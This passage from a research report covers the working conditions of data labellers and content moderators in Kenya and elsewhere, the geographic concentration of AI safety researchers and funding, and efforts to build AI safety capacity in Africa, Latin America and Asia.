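*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the labour-rights group Equidem, describes similar injuries, based on interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. The interviews are good evidence that the problem extends beyond one company or country, but they don't show how common it is.

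### Courts, laws and unions

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued in 2022, saying Sama had dismissed him for trying to form a union. About 185 other moderators sued the following year. Meta argued that it had no activities in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta could face trial there, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

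The moderators have won little since. allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026) reports that a judge postponed rulings due in February 2026. allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* describes an order that only required a Meta director to answer questions about her affidavit, a smaller victory than the headline suggests. The larger case was back in court on 19 October 2026 with the claims still undecided, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026).

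Kenya's parliament has weakened the legal argument the moderators relied on. Amendments approved in August 2026 make the contractor responsible for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work, which in effect shields clients such as Meta, according to Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026). In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) attributes the government's support for Meta to its desire for outsourcing jobs. If that is right, Kenyan workers and Kenyan buyers of AI face the same problem, because a government with little bargaining power is reluctant to upset a foreign supplier or customer.

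Workers have also organised. Ten Kenyan data workers formed a group at the end of 2023 and wanted to start a trade union. That proved difficult in Kenya, so they founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. It had about 1,100 members by June 2026. Five members of the African Content Moderators Union helped write *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kgomo and colleagues, 2025). The Data Workers' Inquiry publishes work by data workers about their conditions, such as *From Data Workers to Data Workers* (Aaliyah, Omar and DLA, 2026), a podcast on how the Kenyan labellers organised.

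These groups have had modest successes. The outsourcing company CloudFactory now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. In June 2026, at a labour conference in Geneva, Kenyan platform workers pressed for an international convention on decent platform work (The Standard, 2026).

### Expert labellers and AI raters

Models now handle most simple labelling, so AI companies increasingly want people who know more than the models. Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors to assess AI answers. It offers up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines and up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania, according to Infobae. These rates are for different skills as well as different countries, so they don't show how much less a Tanzanian doctor would earn for the same task.

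Expert data workers earn more but don't have much more job security. Outlier can close a worker's account immediately and for any reason. A communications specialist who worked for an AI lab through another company told Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that the client cut the time allowed for each task and that she wasn't paid when she ran over. Scale AI and other defendants have agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle wage claims in California, though they deny breaking the law. Well-paid Americans therefore share some complaints with labellers in Nairobi, but have easier access to courts in the companies' home country.

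AI has also taken over some of the rating. Models grade other models' answers, as in the safety institutes' language tests, and write training examples that people only check, as they did for the Taiwanese guard model. This can spare people from reading the worst material, but it also removes jobs. Meta has cut moderation staff and expanded AI moderation, which it says makes 13% fewer mistakes than people. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that employees say the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. Both claims could be true, because an average can hide worse results in smaller languages. In the institutes' tests, AI graders agreed least with people in languages such as Kiswahili, so speakers of those languages may be among the last workers companies can replace.

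### Harm from making models safe

One argument for treating data work as a safety problem is that companies harm some people in order to protect others. The labellers in Nairobi were helping to build ChatGPT's safety filter. If AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI, it would be odd to count the harm the filter prevents but not the harm to the people who helped build it.

A sceptic could reply that harm to data workers is not an AI safety problem, just as a builder's fall from scaffolding at a nuclear power station is not a nuclear accident. The injury is serious, but preventing it takes expertise in construction safety rather than nuclear safety. A filter that data workers help to build may also protect millions of users, including children, so a company might do more harm by refusing to build one.

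The comparison with scaffolding is fair on expertise, but it doesn't excuse the company that ordered the work, and companies rarely have to choose outright between protecting users and protecting workers. Doubling a take-home wage of $2 an hour would have added about $2, or 16%, to OpenAI's hourly bill, ignoring tax. On contracts worth $200,000, that is about $32,000. Companies could also share labelled collections of harmful text, so that fewer people have to read it. Rotating workers to limit their daily exposure might also help, although Spence and DeMarco's results are correlations and don't prove that it would.

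### Do poor conditions make worse safety data?

A separate argument is that poor treatment of data workers could make models less safe. Hurried or frightened workers may label badly, and a filter trained on bad labels will miss dangerous text or block harmless text. This would matter even under a narrow definition of AI safety.

There are good reasons to suspect such an effect. Three of Sama's labellers told Perrigo that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. Some passages were more than 1,000 words long. At 250 a shift, a labeller has just over two minutes for each, which is too little to read 1,000 words carefully. At 70, the average is nearly eight minutes. The quality of the labels therefore depends heavily on which account is right.

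Penalties can also discourage careful judgement. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) quotes a moderator from Tigray who had to judge posts about the war there. Ambiguous posts slowed him down and lowered his scores, which reduced his bonus, so a worker in his position has a reason to guess. Some workers told Fairwork that they feared for their next contract, and that fear may also lead workers to keep quiet about an instruction that makes no sense.

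These accounts show a plausible cause but not its effect on the data. Companies can also correct some careless mistakes, for example by having three people label each passage and using the majority's answer. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If haste doubles each person's error rate to 20%, the majority's error rate rises nearly fourfold, to 10.4%. But the labellers will also disagree more often, so the company can tell that something is wrong.

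A narrow guideline causes a different kind of error. If it requires labellers to mark a harmless local expression as hate speech, all three will make the same mistake. Adding more labellers won't help, and their perfect agreement will make the labels look reliable. A guideline can therefore determine whose judgement counts. A Kenyan labeller who applies a rule written in San Francisco contributes her reading speed and her English, but her labels may not reflect her own view of what is dangerous in Kenya.

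The audit of Hausa, Swahili and French safety data gives some support to the concern about guidelines. Its Kenyan fact-checkers often disagreed, perhaps because the categories did not fit local speech, and a majority vote would have hidden the problem. But the audit did not compare well-treated workers with badly treated ones, so it does not settle the concern about pay and pressure.

Researchers could test the effect of working conditions directly by randomly assigning labellers to a two-minute or an eight-minute limit, with the same passages and hourly pay. Half of each group could mark a passage as unclear and ask about it without losing a bonus. The researchers would then train one filter on each group's labels and compare what the filters missed. They could use mild material to avoid hurting anyone. If the filters performed equally well, the argument from data quality would be much weaker,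 though the injuries would still matter as much as before.

### Is it better left to labour-rights specialists?

Many experts on data work treat it as a labour-rights problem. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* attributes the exploitation to weak enforcement and cross-border subcontracting, both familiar problems in the garment industry. The usual remedies are living wages, longer contracts, unions and laws that hold the client responsible, none of which requires an understanding of neural networks. Labour researchers can also point to some results. Sama made or promised 22 changes during Fairwork's latest assessment.

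Defenders of the industry add that the jobs can be better than the alternatives. Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage. Some workers valued the jobs despite the material. One labeller recalled that when Sama told them it was ending the OpenAI work to protect them, they answered that the work was how they provided for their families. In Spence and DeMarco's study, half of the moderators who had come from customer support said the move had improved their wellbeing.

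The claim about alternatives needs a better test. Kenya has no single minimum wage, so the "four times" figure depends on the job chosen for comparison. The national average of $540 a month is also a poor comparison, because a young graduate without an offer can't just choose a job that pays the average. Researchers would need to follow similar applicants who did and did not get data work and compare their income and health a few years later.

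Even if the jobs pay better, that would not justify injuries a company could cheaply prevent. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, argues in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that governments are giving away abundant, educated labour without fighting for protections in return. The workers who spoke to AlgorithmWatch wanted better treatment, not an end to the jobs. Their position is difficult because publicity and lawsuits may improve conditions at one contractor but also persuade its clients to leave. Rules that apply to the client in every country would therefore protect workers better than pressure on a single contractor.

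Labour specialists should therefore lead on wages, contracts and injury, but they need help from the AI companies that buy the work. Fairwork has started a certification scheme in which these companies write labour standards into their suppliers' contracts. The companies' safety teams could support the scheme, since they often decide what material people must label and how quickly.

Safety researchers are better placed than labour inspectors to study how working conditions affect models, because inspectors can't retrain a filter to see what changes. Researchers could start by publishing more about their own data, including who wrote the guidelines, how long labellers had for each item, whether they could ask questions, and how often they disagreed. A labour inspector could use the same record to check whether workers could meet the contractor's targets.

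## Where are AI safety researchers and their funding concentrated, and why?

Few AI safety researchers seem to live in the countries that supply most of the data work. More exact estimates are difficult because nobody keeps a register of the field. Any count depends on who is included, and narrower definitions make the field look more American and British.

### Counting people

About 1,100 people work full-time in AI safety, according to a public list from September 2025, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. The list's author searched for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each.

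The list does not give each organisation's country, but most are easy to work out. Five organisations are Chinese and have 45 staff between them, about 4% of all staff on the list. Britain's AI Security Institute alone has 75. None of the organisations is based in Africa, Latin America or India.

The staff estimates have large errors in both directions. A researcher at a Berkeley centre put its technical staff at 18, but the list had 10. A Cambridge centre was listed with 25 people, but one of its members thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The list also leaves out academics who study safety but don't belong to a safety organisation, and the Berkeley researcher noticed that many Chinese groups were missing.

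Chinese publications support that last complaint. The list includes only ten technical researchers in China, all in one Peking University group. But by spring 2024 Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks safety work, was already finding nearly 15 Chinese papers and preprints on frontier safety a month, from 11 main research groups and some smaller ones. Ten people can't have written all of these, so the list is a better guide to who works for self-described safety organisations than to who does safety research.

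### Counting papers

The broadest count of articles comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* database at Georgetown University in Washington. An article counts for a country if at least one author works there. Between 2019 and 2024 the United States had 11,829 articles (21% of the world total), China 6,772 (12%) and Germany 2,588 (5%). China's output grew by 365% over the period and US output by 66%.

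Those shares imply a world total of about 56,000 articles, some 25 times the number of safety papers that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences. Part of the difference comes from how AI safety is defined. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research on the topic*, the Georgetown researchers chose a broad definition that isn't limited to existential risk.

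America's share is much larger among the articles that other researchers cite most. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) looked at the most-cited tenth of safety articles from each year, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* did the same for AI as a whole:

| Most-cited tenth of articles | With American authors | With Chinese authors | With European authors |
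|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 58% | 20% | 15% |
| All AI research | 36% | 31% | 19% |

American researchers therefore have a bigger lead in safety than in AI generally. The Emerging Technology Observatory's later analysis, *Still a drop in the bucket*, again found fewer Chinese authors relative to American authors in safety research than in other AI research. The shares have probably changed since, because Chinese output is growing fast.

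All these figures cover only articles with an English title or abstract, so the Chinese totals are minimums. Nobody seems to have measured how many articles this leaves out. The omission probably matters more for work on standards and regulation than for technical papers, since the big machine-learning conferences publish in English.

Most safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS now come from outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at these conferences were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. At the two held so far in 2026, 150 of 954 were (16%). The search missed some of these links, but not nearly enough to explain the fall. A list of safety organisations therefore covers a shrinking share of the research, and the rest could be spread more widely around the world.

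### Research on AI bias is concentrated too

Many of the harms that African and Latin American researchers emphasise are closer to AI ethics than to mainstream AI safety. If ethics researchers were spread more evenly, they might offset some of the imbalance. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) tested this for AI bias research, one part of the field. Several of them work at a research centre in Nepal.

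The 692 papers in the sample, nearly all published since 2015, are counted by the country of the first author, who has usually led the work. The United States had 337 (48.7%), China 51, Britain 47 and Germany 39. India had 20, the most of any country in the regions that Shrestha and colleagues describe as underrepresented.

The Gini coefficient, which economists usually use to measure income inequality, was 0.78 for the number of papers per country across all 52 countries in the collection. It is 0 when every country has the same number of papers and close to 1 when one country has them all. The formula divides the average difference in paper counts between pairs of countries by twice the average count per country. The score would be about the same if 11 of the countries shared all the papers equally and the other 41 had none.

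The coefficient of 0.78 understates the concentration because the 52 countries exclude those with no papers. Including every other member of the United Nations would raise it to about 0.94.

American researchers were most dominant in general work on fairness, where they led 58.3% of papers, compared with 45.2% in health care. General fairness work supplies definitions and tests to specialised areas such as health care, and Shrestha and colleagues worry that this spreads assumptions from a few countries to all the others. They acknowledge that their data can't show whether the resulting methods work worse elsewhere.

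Shrestha and colleagues relied mostly on English-language databases based in richer countries, which exaggerates the imbalance to an unknown degree. They think better coverage would reduce the imbalance but not reverse it. The 48.7% figure also should not be compared with the Georgetown figure of 21% for safety, because the methods differ. The Georgetown database includes tens of thousands of articles, while Shrestha and colleagues screened a small collection by hand and added papers by following citations, which favours work that is already well known.

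An older and larger review, *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024), also found that the focus was overwhelmingly on North America and Europe. It examined 1,570 papers and recorded both the places they discussed and where their authors worked. Like the newer review, it excluded work in languages other than English. Ethics researchers are therefore better placed than safety researchers to deal with harms in poorer countries mainly because of what they study, rather than where they live.

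### Counting money

Funding figures are less reliable than publication figures. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety and expects the total to pass $1 billion in 2027.

Another approach is to add up individual grants whose amounts are public, which total about $764 million in a record covering 2005 to June 2026. That includes $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British government research agency, so British public money makes up about 30% of the total. Canada, the US National Science Foundation and Australia account for another $76 million. If ChinaTalk's estimate is even roughly right, the record is missing most philanthropic money. Neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may be the largest sum.

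Britain's AI safety institute has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million, roughly a ninth as much. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the British figure at £360 million, but this must cover several years, so it can't be compared with one year of American spending. The same article lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, but Latin America has none in operation.

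British funding will grow by $250 million, which the American chipmaker Nvidia announced for AI safety research in Britain in October 2026. Britain, the field's second centre, therefore relies partly on money from the United States, the first. Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, reports a concern that the money could make Britain more dependent on American technology.

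The best figure for Latin America is one Brazilian researcher's estimate that Coefficient Giving, the American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has spent roughly $800,000 on building up safety research in the region, in a handful of grants. Coefficient Giving is the region's main safety funder. Its total for Latin America over several years is about a third of 1% of what Western philanthropists give in a single year, based on the low end of ChinaTalk's range. The national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research but have no identifiable safety programmes.

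### An early start in a few places

Part of the explanation is historical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, when hardly anyone else was studying the dangers of advanced AI. Large donations began about ten years later and went mostly to people who were already known in the field or worked near them. Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley in 2016, $30 million to OpenAI in San Francisco in 2017 and $55 million to a new policy centre at Georgetown in 2019.

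An early lead can last because researchers move to where their colleagues are. But it can't be the only explanation, since the United States also leads in bias research, which has different founders and depends less on these donors. Some of the causes must apply to AI research in general, such as rich universities and a long history of computer science. In the table above, the American share of the most-cited work is 22 percentage points higher in safety than in AI as a whole. That difference is a rough measure of how much is due to causes specific to safety.

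### Jobs and model access at AI companies

The most obvious of these specific causes is that the leading Western AI companies employ many safety researchers and are based mainly in San Francisco and London. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI that selected companies and universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies had 255 papers and the universities had 438. Safety and reliability made up 20% of the companies' research on generative AI and 14% of the universities'.

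Company researchers also contribute to many papers that others lead. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences mentioned above but led only 42. Bias research shows a similar pattern. Among the leading institutions, Google contributed the most to general fairness work, but universities more often supplied the first author. Students in Berkeley or London can meet these potential co-authors at seminars, while a student in Accra would probably have to write to them without having met them.

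Companies also decide who may examine a model before its release. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States given access for safety testing, News Times reports. The institute's staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Britain may have gained access because its testers were good, or because the company already knew and trusted them. The testers gained experience that their counterparts in India or Kenya could not get.

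Limited access to models is a bigger barrier for some subjects than others. Researchers who test a company's newest model for dangerous abilities need the company's cooperation, but those who study how models work internally can use open-weight models, which are now nearly as good as closed ones. If model access were the main cause of concentration, research on open-weight models should be spreading faster than research on closed ones. Researchers could check this using existing collections of papers.

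### Funders and the people they know

Coefficient Giving has unusual influence over independent research. It appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the 2,328 conference papers. The next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8. If Coefficient Giving rarely hears from good researchers in a region, those researchers have few other funders to approach.

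People in AI safety often say that the field's funders rely on personal networks. A small grant-making team can't easily judge an unfamiliar university or a reference from somebody it has never met. Funding people whom trusted colleagues recommend is an easy way to avoid bad grants, but it also keeps money in the same cities.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because grant records list recipients but not applicants. If a funder made few grants in Africa because it received few good applications, it would need to advertise and train people there. If it rejected good applications because it didn't recognise the referees, it should change how it assesses applications. Funders could settle the question by publishing applicants' countries as well as recipients'.

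Relying on foreign donors causes problems even when the grants arrive. The Brazilian researcher reports that some Latin American institutions hesitate to join safety programmes because they don't want to look like branches of somebody else's project. Support can also disappear suddenly. The FTX Future Fund gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety in 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed that November, ending outreach in Latin America that the fund had been paying for.

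### Mentors, travel and computing power

New researchers usually enter the field through a fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises them for a few months. The best known, MATS, is based in Berkeley and led 48 of the conference papers, more than any AI company or university. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. It selects people who are already keen and able, so many of them might have entered the field without it. But the figure suggests that people who miss out on such a programme lack the usual route into the field.

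Mentors are scarce elsewhere because the field is young. The oldest Latin American safety groups date from 2022, so hardly anyone in them has had time to become a senior researcher. The largest, in Buenos Aires, has a couple of hundred members and produces papers on central topics such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. Its members do much of this work in short research competitions, and no Latin American university has a technical alignment laboratory that could employ them afterwards. Those who want a career in the field mostly leave the region, so the next students have fewer mentors.

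Visas and travel costs make it harder to find a mentor abroad. Someone who can't get a visa in time can't take up a fellowship in Berkeley, and a week at a conference in North America can cost a student in a poorer country several months' income. The size of this effect is unknown, because counts of fellows and published authors can't include people who were refused a visa or who never applied because they expected a refusal.

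Computing power costs roughly the same in dollars everywhere, so it takes up a larger share of a small university's budget than a large one's. Gifts from companies could narrow this gap, but they may also go to regions that are already well off. The News' *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, for example, carries a headline about Google giving European researchers access to frontier models and $3 million worth of computing. The cost of computing hinders some kinds of research more than others. Retraining a large model with different safety data is expensive, whereas writing 500 test questions in Hausa mainly takes Hausa speakers' time.

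### Demand for applied work

Researchers also have good reasons to choose other subjects. Latin American universities have strong groups in machine learning and language processing, and Brazilian researchers have built tests based on the country's university entrance, law and medical exams. Hospitals and courts can use the results immediately. The largest grants in the region have gone to LatamGPT, a language model trained on regional text and meant to represent Latin American languages and reduce dependence on foreign models.

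This work overlaps with safety, since a model that fails a Brazilian medical exam may give dangerous advice in a Brazilian clinic, and the skills needed to build the exam are also useful for testing guardrails. But the groups doing it would not usually appear on a list of AI safety organisations. Some of the apparent shortage of safety researchers in Latin America therefore comes from what people call their work. The rest is a real shortage, because the region has few jobs for people who want to study deception or loss of control.

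### Why China has papers but few independent jobs

China has leading AI companies, plenty of experienced researchers and its own frontier models, so none of the causes that limit research in Latin America or Africa explains its situation very well. ChinaTalk argues that the constraint is a lack of money for independent organisations.

Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, mostly to established causes such as health and education. A 2016 law places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and another law from that year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved partner. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese nonprofits got 80–90% of their funding from abroad before the second law and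 80–90% from within China a few years later. An American foundation that wanted to fund safety research in Beijing would therefore need the government's approval.

In China, the state pays for much of the work through organisations that also do other things. For example, Shanghai AI Laboratory has a safety programme responsible for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database, but it also develops language models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is a network of existing organisations with no separate budget or staff. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI, but the network was not set up to test models as the British institute does.

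ChinaTalk's explanation fits the figures. China ranks second in safety papers, which academics and state laboratory researchers can write as part of their ordinary jobs, but it has few staff at dedicated safety organisations. How much this difference matters is less clear. The ChinaTalk writer, who used to live in Beijing, values independent groups because they can spend years on ideas that governments and companies don't yet consider important. State laboratories, however, can give researchers more computing power and more influence over national standards.

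Chinese companies may also create more AI safety jobs. In October 2026, ByteDance's research unit, Seed, began recruiting ten people for a new alignment and preparedness team, which a state-backed newspaper described as the first at a leading Chinese AI developer. The News reports that the team will get computing resources comparable to those of the people building the models. The jobs are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, in the San Francisco Bay Area.

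### How small disadvantages multiply

A researcher usually has to get past several of these barriers in turn, so a moderate disadvantage at each one can add up to a large one overall. In an invented example, students in London and Lagos each need a mentor, a grant, a visa or local place to work, enough computing power and finally a job. A student in London has a 60% chance of getting each one, and a student in Lagos has a 40% chance. If the chances are independent, about 8 in 100 London students end up in the field, compared with 1 in 100 Lagos students.

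Removing one barrier therefore achieves less than its supporters might hope. If a visa scheme raised the Lagos student's chance at that step to 60%, the chance of getting through all five steps would rise from about 1.0% to 1.5%. But the steps are not independent. A good mentor can recommend a student to a funder, share a computing budget and later offer a job, so one senior researcher who stays in Lagos could improve the odds at four of the five steps.

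## What has been done to build research capacity elsewhere, and with what results?

A senior researcher who stays in Lagos or Buenos Aires could help many beginners, but somebody first has to train and employ that person. Volunteers, universities, governments and international organisations have all tried to do this. Most of their efforts are less than five years old, so there is more evidence of how many people took part than of what they did afterwards.

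### Training programmes and communities

Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, whose members come mainly from around the University of Buenos Aires. Beginners can take a course that the hub runs with BlueDot, a British organisation that teaches AI safety. They can then join a club that discusses new papers and attend weekly workshops where members reproduce recent experiments in code. The AI Safety Argentina scholarship provides a mentor and a stipend for six months. It is the closest thing Latin America has to a regular route from undergraduate study to a first paper.

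Besides their work on monitoring, the hub's members have published on AI debate, in which two models argue opposite sides to help a person judge a question too hard to answer alone. Members have also built tools to make tests for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge more reliable, and looked for weaknesses in a proposal to ban superintelligence. Some wrote their papers with established researchers abroad. Many of the projects begin in short competitions, which leave no time to follow up a surprising result.

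Two older programmes that were once the best-known ways into the field in Latin America have closed: Condor Camp, founded by Brazilians, and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. A Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's safety work concludes that there was enough interest to start them but the field was too small to sustain them. Former participants may now be working in the field, so the closures don't show that the training was poor.

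In Kenya, the ILINA Program supports African researchers who study severe AI risks. Its founder, Cecil Abungu, co-wrote the papers on highly capable AI and on Africa-centric evaluations discussed earlier. Those papers are better evidence of results than an attendance figure would be, but they cover policy and test design and include no new experiments on models.

The organiser of a safety course in Nigeria says that most participants, who include researchers and officials, had never come across ideas such as alignment. The organiser also says that there is almost no funding and that no more than about ten people do AI safety work in Africa. The organiser must be defining that work narrowly, because *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* has 25 authors, most of them at African institutions. A reader replied with a list of African groups, including one the organiser had not heard of, so some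 of the isolation may take little money to fix.

Groups elsewhere include AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, and WhiteBox Research in Manila, which trains people in interpretability. Some programmes are very small. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a three-month AI governance fellowship for four researchers who have a doctorate from a Southern African university or are studying for one. The fellows are expected to produce academic and policy papers. With only four fellows, the organisers could easily report what each was doing two years later.

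MATS, the Berkeley fellowship, reports what its former participants go on to do, and smaller programmes could do the same. Donors who see only the number of participants would choose a course that taught 200 people and produced two researchers over one that taught 20 and produced five.

### University and research centres

Unlike volunteer groups, universities can offer salaries, doctoral places and a base that outlasts a grant. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security launched on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The University of Cape Town runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance. According to Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the hub is the twelfth laboratory in a network at public universities in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to concentrate on policy and governance. IDRC and Britain's Foreign Office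 fund the network.

Several of the people behind the hub also helped to write the African agenda, in which Segun and colleagues recommend five steps:

- policies that put the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

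The hub can do research for all of these, but only governments can create the institute and the forum. The language tests look like the best of the five for a university to start with. They need speakers of the languages more than expensive computers, and they would fill gaps like the missing Hausa material on self-harm.

The hub is little more than a year old, so its stated aims are still better documented than its effects. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) has a chapter on the African safety agenda. The centre's best-known product is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which Segun and colleagues used to count African countries with some activity on AI safety. The centre scheduled a second edition of the index for July 2026. Comparing the two editions could show whether African governments have done more since 2023, but not whether the hub caused any increase.

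Another project began on 1 April 2026 and will run until March 2030, according to *New transdisciplinary project on AI governance in Africa (AI PAN-AFRICANISM)* by ZeMKI, a research centre at the University of Bremen in Germany. The project's researchers will publish regular analyses of African AI policies and work with officials and campaigners on rules that reflect African priorities. The Volkswagen Foundation granted €1,873,314 to a consortium of four organisations, according to Adewale's *Africa Must Strive to Shape Global AI Agenda, Says MRA’s Executive Director*. If split equally, the grant would give each organisation about €117,000 a year, enough to fund a few researchers but not a laboratory.

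The project runs for four years, which is long for this field. A doctoral student could finish a thesis in that time, whereas a three-month fellow could barely finish a paper. But the coordinator is a political scientist in Bremen, iAfrica reports. The executive director of Media Rights Agenda, one of the African partners, says Africans must become co-authors of AI governance. Coordination from Germany is compatible with that aim if the African partners choose the research questions. It would do less for African research capacity if the experience of running a large project stays in Germany.

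### Government institutes and their network

Governments began to coordinate their testing in November 2024, when they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and none are from Latin America or South Asia.

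In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government. The new name leaves out "safety" and describes the narrower job of agreeing on how to measure what AI systems do. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announces a list of practices the members agree on for automated tests, along with questions they have not settled.

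Kenya joined without a dedicated institute, and Segun and colleagues found none anywhere in Africa in 2025. Kenya's most concrete contribution has been to the joint tests in Kiswahili, including the fraud cases that Kenyans wrote. This work gave the other members local knowledge and presumably gave the Kenyans practice in testing. But the last joint test took place in July 2025, and if Kenya tests only when its partners organise something, it has gained less than a country that can run its own tests.

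The Asian members, Singapore, Japan and South Korea, started with many more resources, including rich universities, technology companies and officials used to setting technical standards. Singapore's institute led the first language tests, and the network met in Seoul in 2026 alongside a large machine-learning conference. These countries show that an institute outside the West can influence international work, but they are a poor guide to what a government with Kenya's budget could achieve.

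India has an institute but is not on the network's membership list, even though the UK AI Security Institute said the network would meet at India's summit in February 2026. China's counterpart, the group of existing organisations described in the previous section, is not on the list either. Two of the countries with the most AI users are therefore outside the main forum where governments compare testing methods.

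Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that it had worked because of early political support, freedom to operate, money and the ability to attract very good people. A country without a leading AI laboratory can't recruit from one as Britain did, but it can use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software. A team in Nairobi using Inspect would still need computing power and its own research questions, and it would have no access to unreleased models.

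Poorer countries could also share an institute. The South-East Asian group ASEAN agreed in 2025 to form an AI Safety Network, which might let Laos or Cambodia draw on testers in Singapore. Some researchers want a similar task force under the African AI Council. Segun and colleagues point out that Africa already has computer incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks. Adding a few AI testers to these teams would probably be quicker than starting an institute, although, given their background, the teams would focus more on hacking and fraud than on, say, medical advice.

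### Does Brazil have a safety institute?

CEPA includes Brazil among the countries that have established one, but *AI for the Good of All* (2025), Brazil's national AI plan, only promises a National Center for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI. The center would study the risks, security, transparency and trustworthiness of AI. In a table published in April 2025, the Brazilian government set aside R$40 million for it.

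On 20 August 2026 Brazil's government announced that its planned AI centre would be at the Federal University of Minas Gerais and receive about R$50 million over two years. TNOnline's *Governo lança plano de IA que inclui supercomputadores* reports that it will begin as a research centre on good practice and safety standards, and that the government does not expect it to intervene with the large platforms. Veja's *Lula anuncia investimentos de R$ 2,3 bilhões em inteligência artificial* adds that it will evaluate AI systems and look for bias. The centre could do some of an AI safety institute's work, but as of August 2026 Brazil had no operating institute, and it does not belong to the international network of such institutes.

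Brazil has more than one proposed AI institute, which may cause confusion. At the 2025 Paris summit, Brazil said it would build an institute for environmental uses of AI. Two Brazilian research organisations, CEBRI and ITS-Rio, have proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. It would be independently governed, advise and develop methods, and leave enforcement to existing regulators. CEBRI and ITS-Rio included "opportunities" in the name partly because they see growing concern that talk of existential threats exaggerates the risks. That might win over ministers who want investment, but an institute that has to promote AI as well as test it may hesitate to publish bad results.

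The centre gets about 2% of the government's package of just over R$2.3 billion. Most of the rest is for two supercomputers. One is part of a partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek that is also meant to train 3,000 people. Universities will be able to use the R$1 billion machine in Rio Grande do Norte, and a committee will decide which projects get priority. The committee's criteria could matter as much to Brazilian safety researchers as the centre's budget, because time on that machine would let them retrain large models without a foreign grant.

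### The UN panel and the summits

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI spreads its seats more widely than any of the institutions above. It has 40 members, who serve as individuals, and no more than two can have the same nationality. Americans and Chinese can therefore hold at most four seats in total, a far smaller share than they have of the most-cited safety articles.

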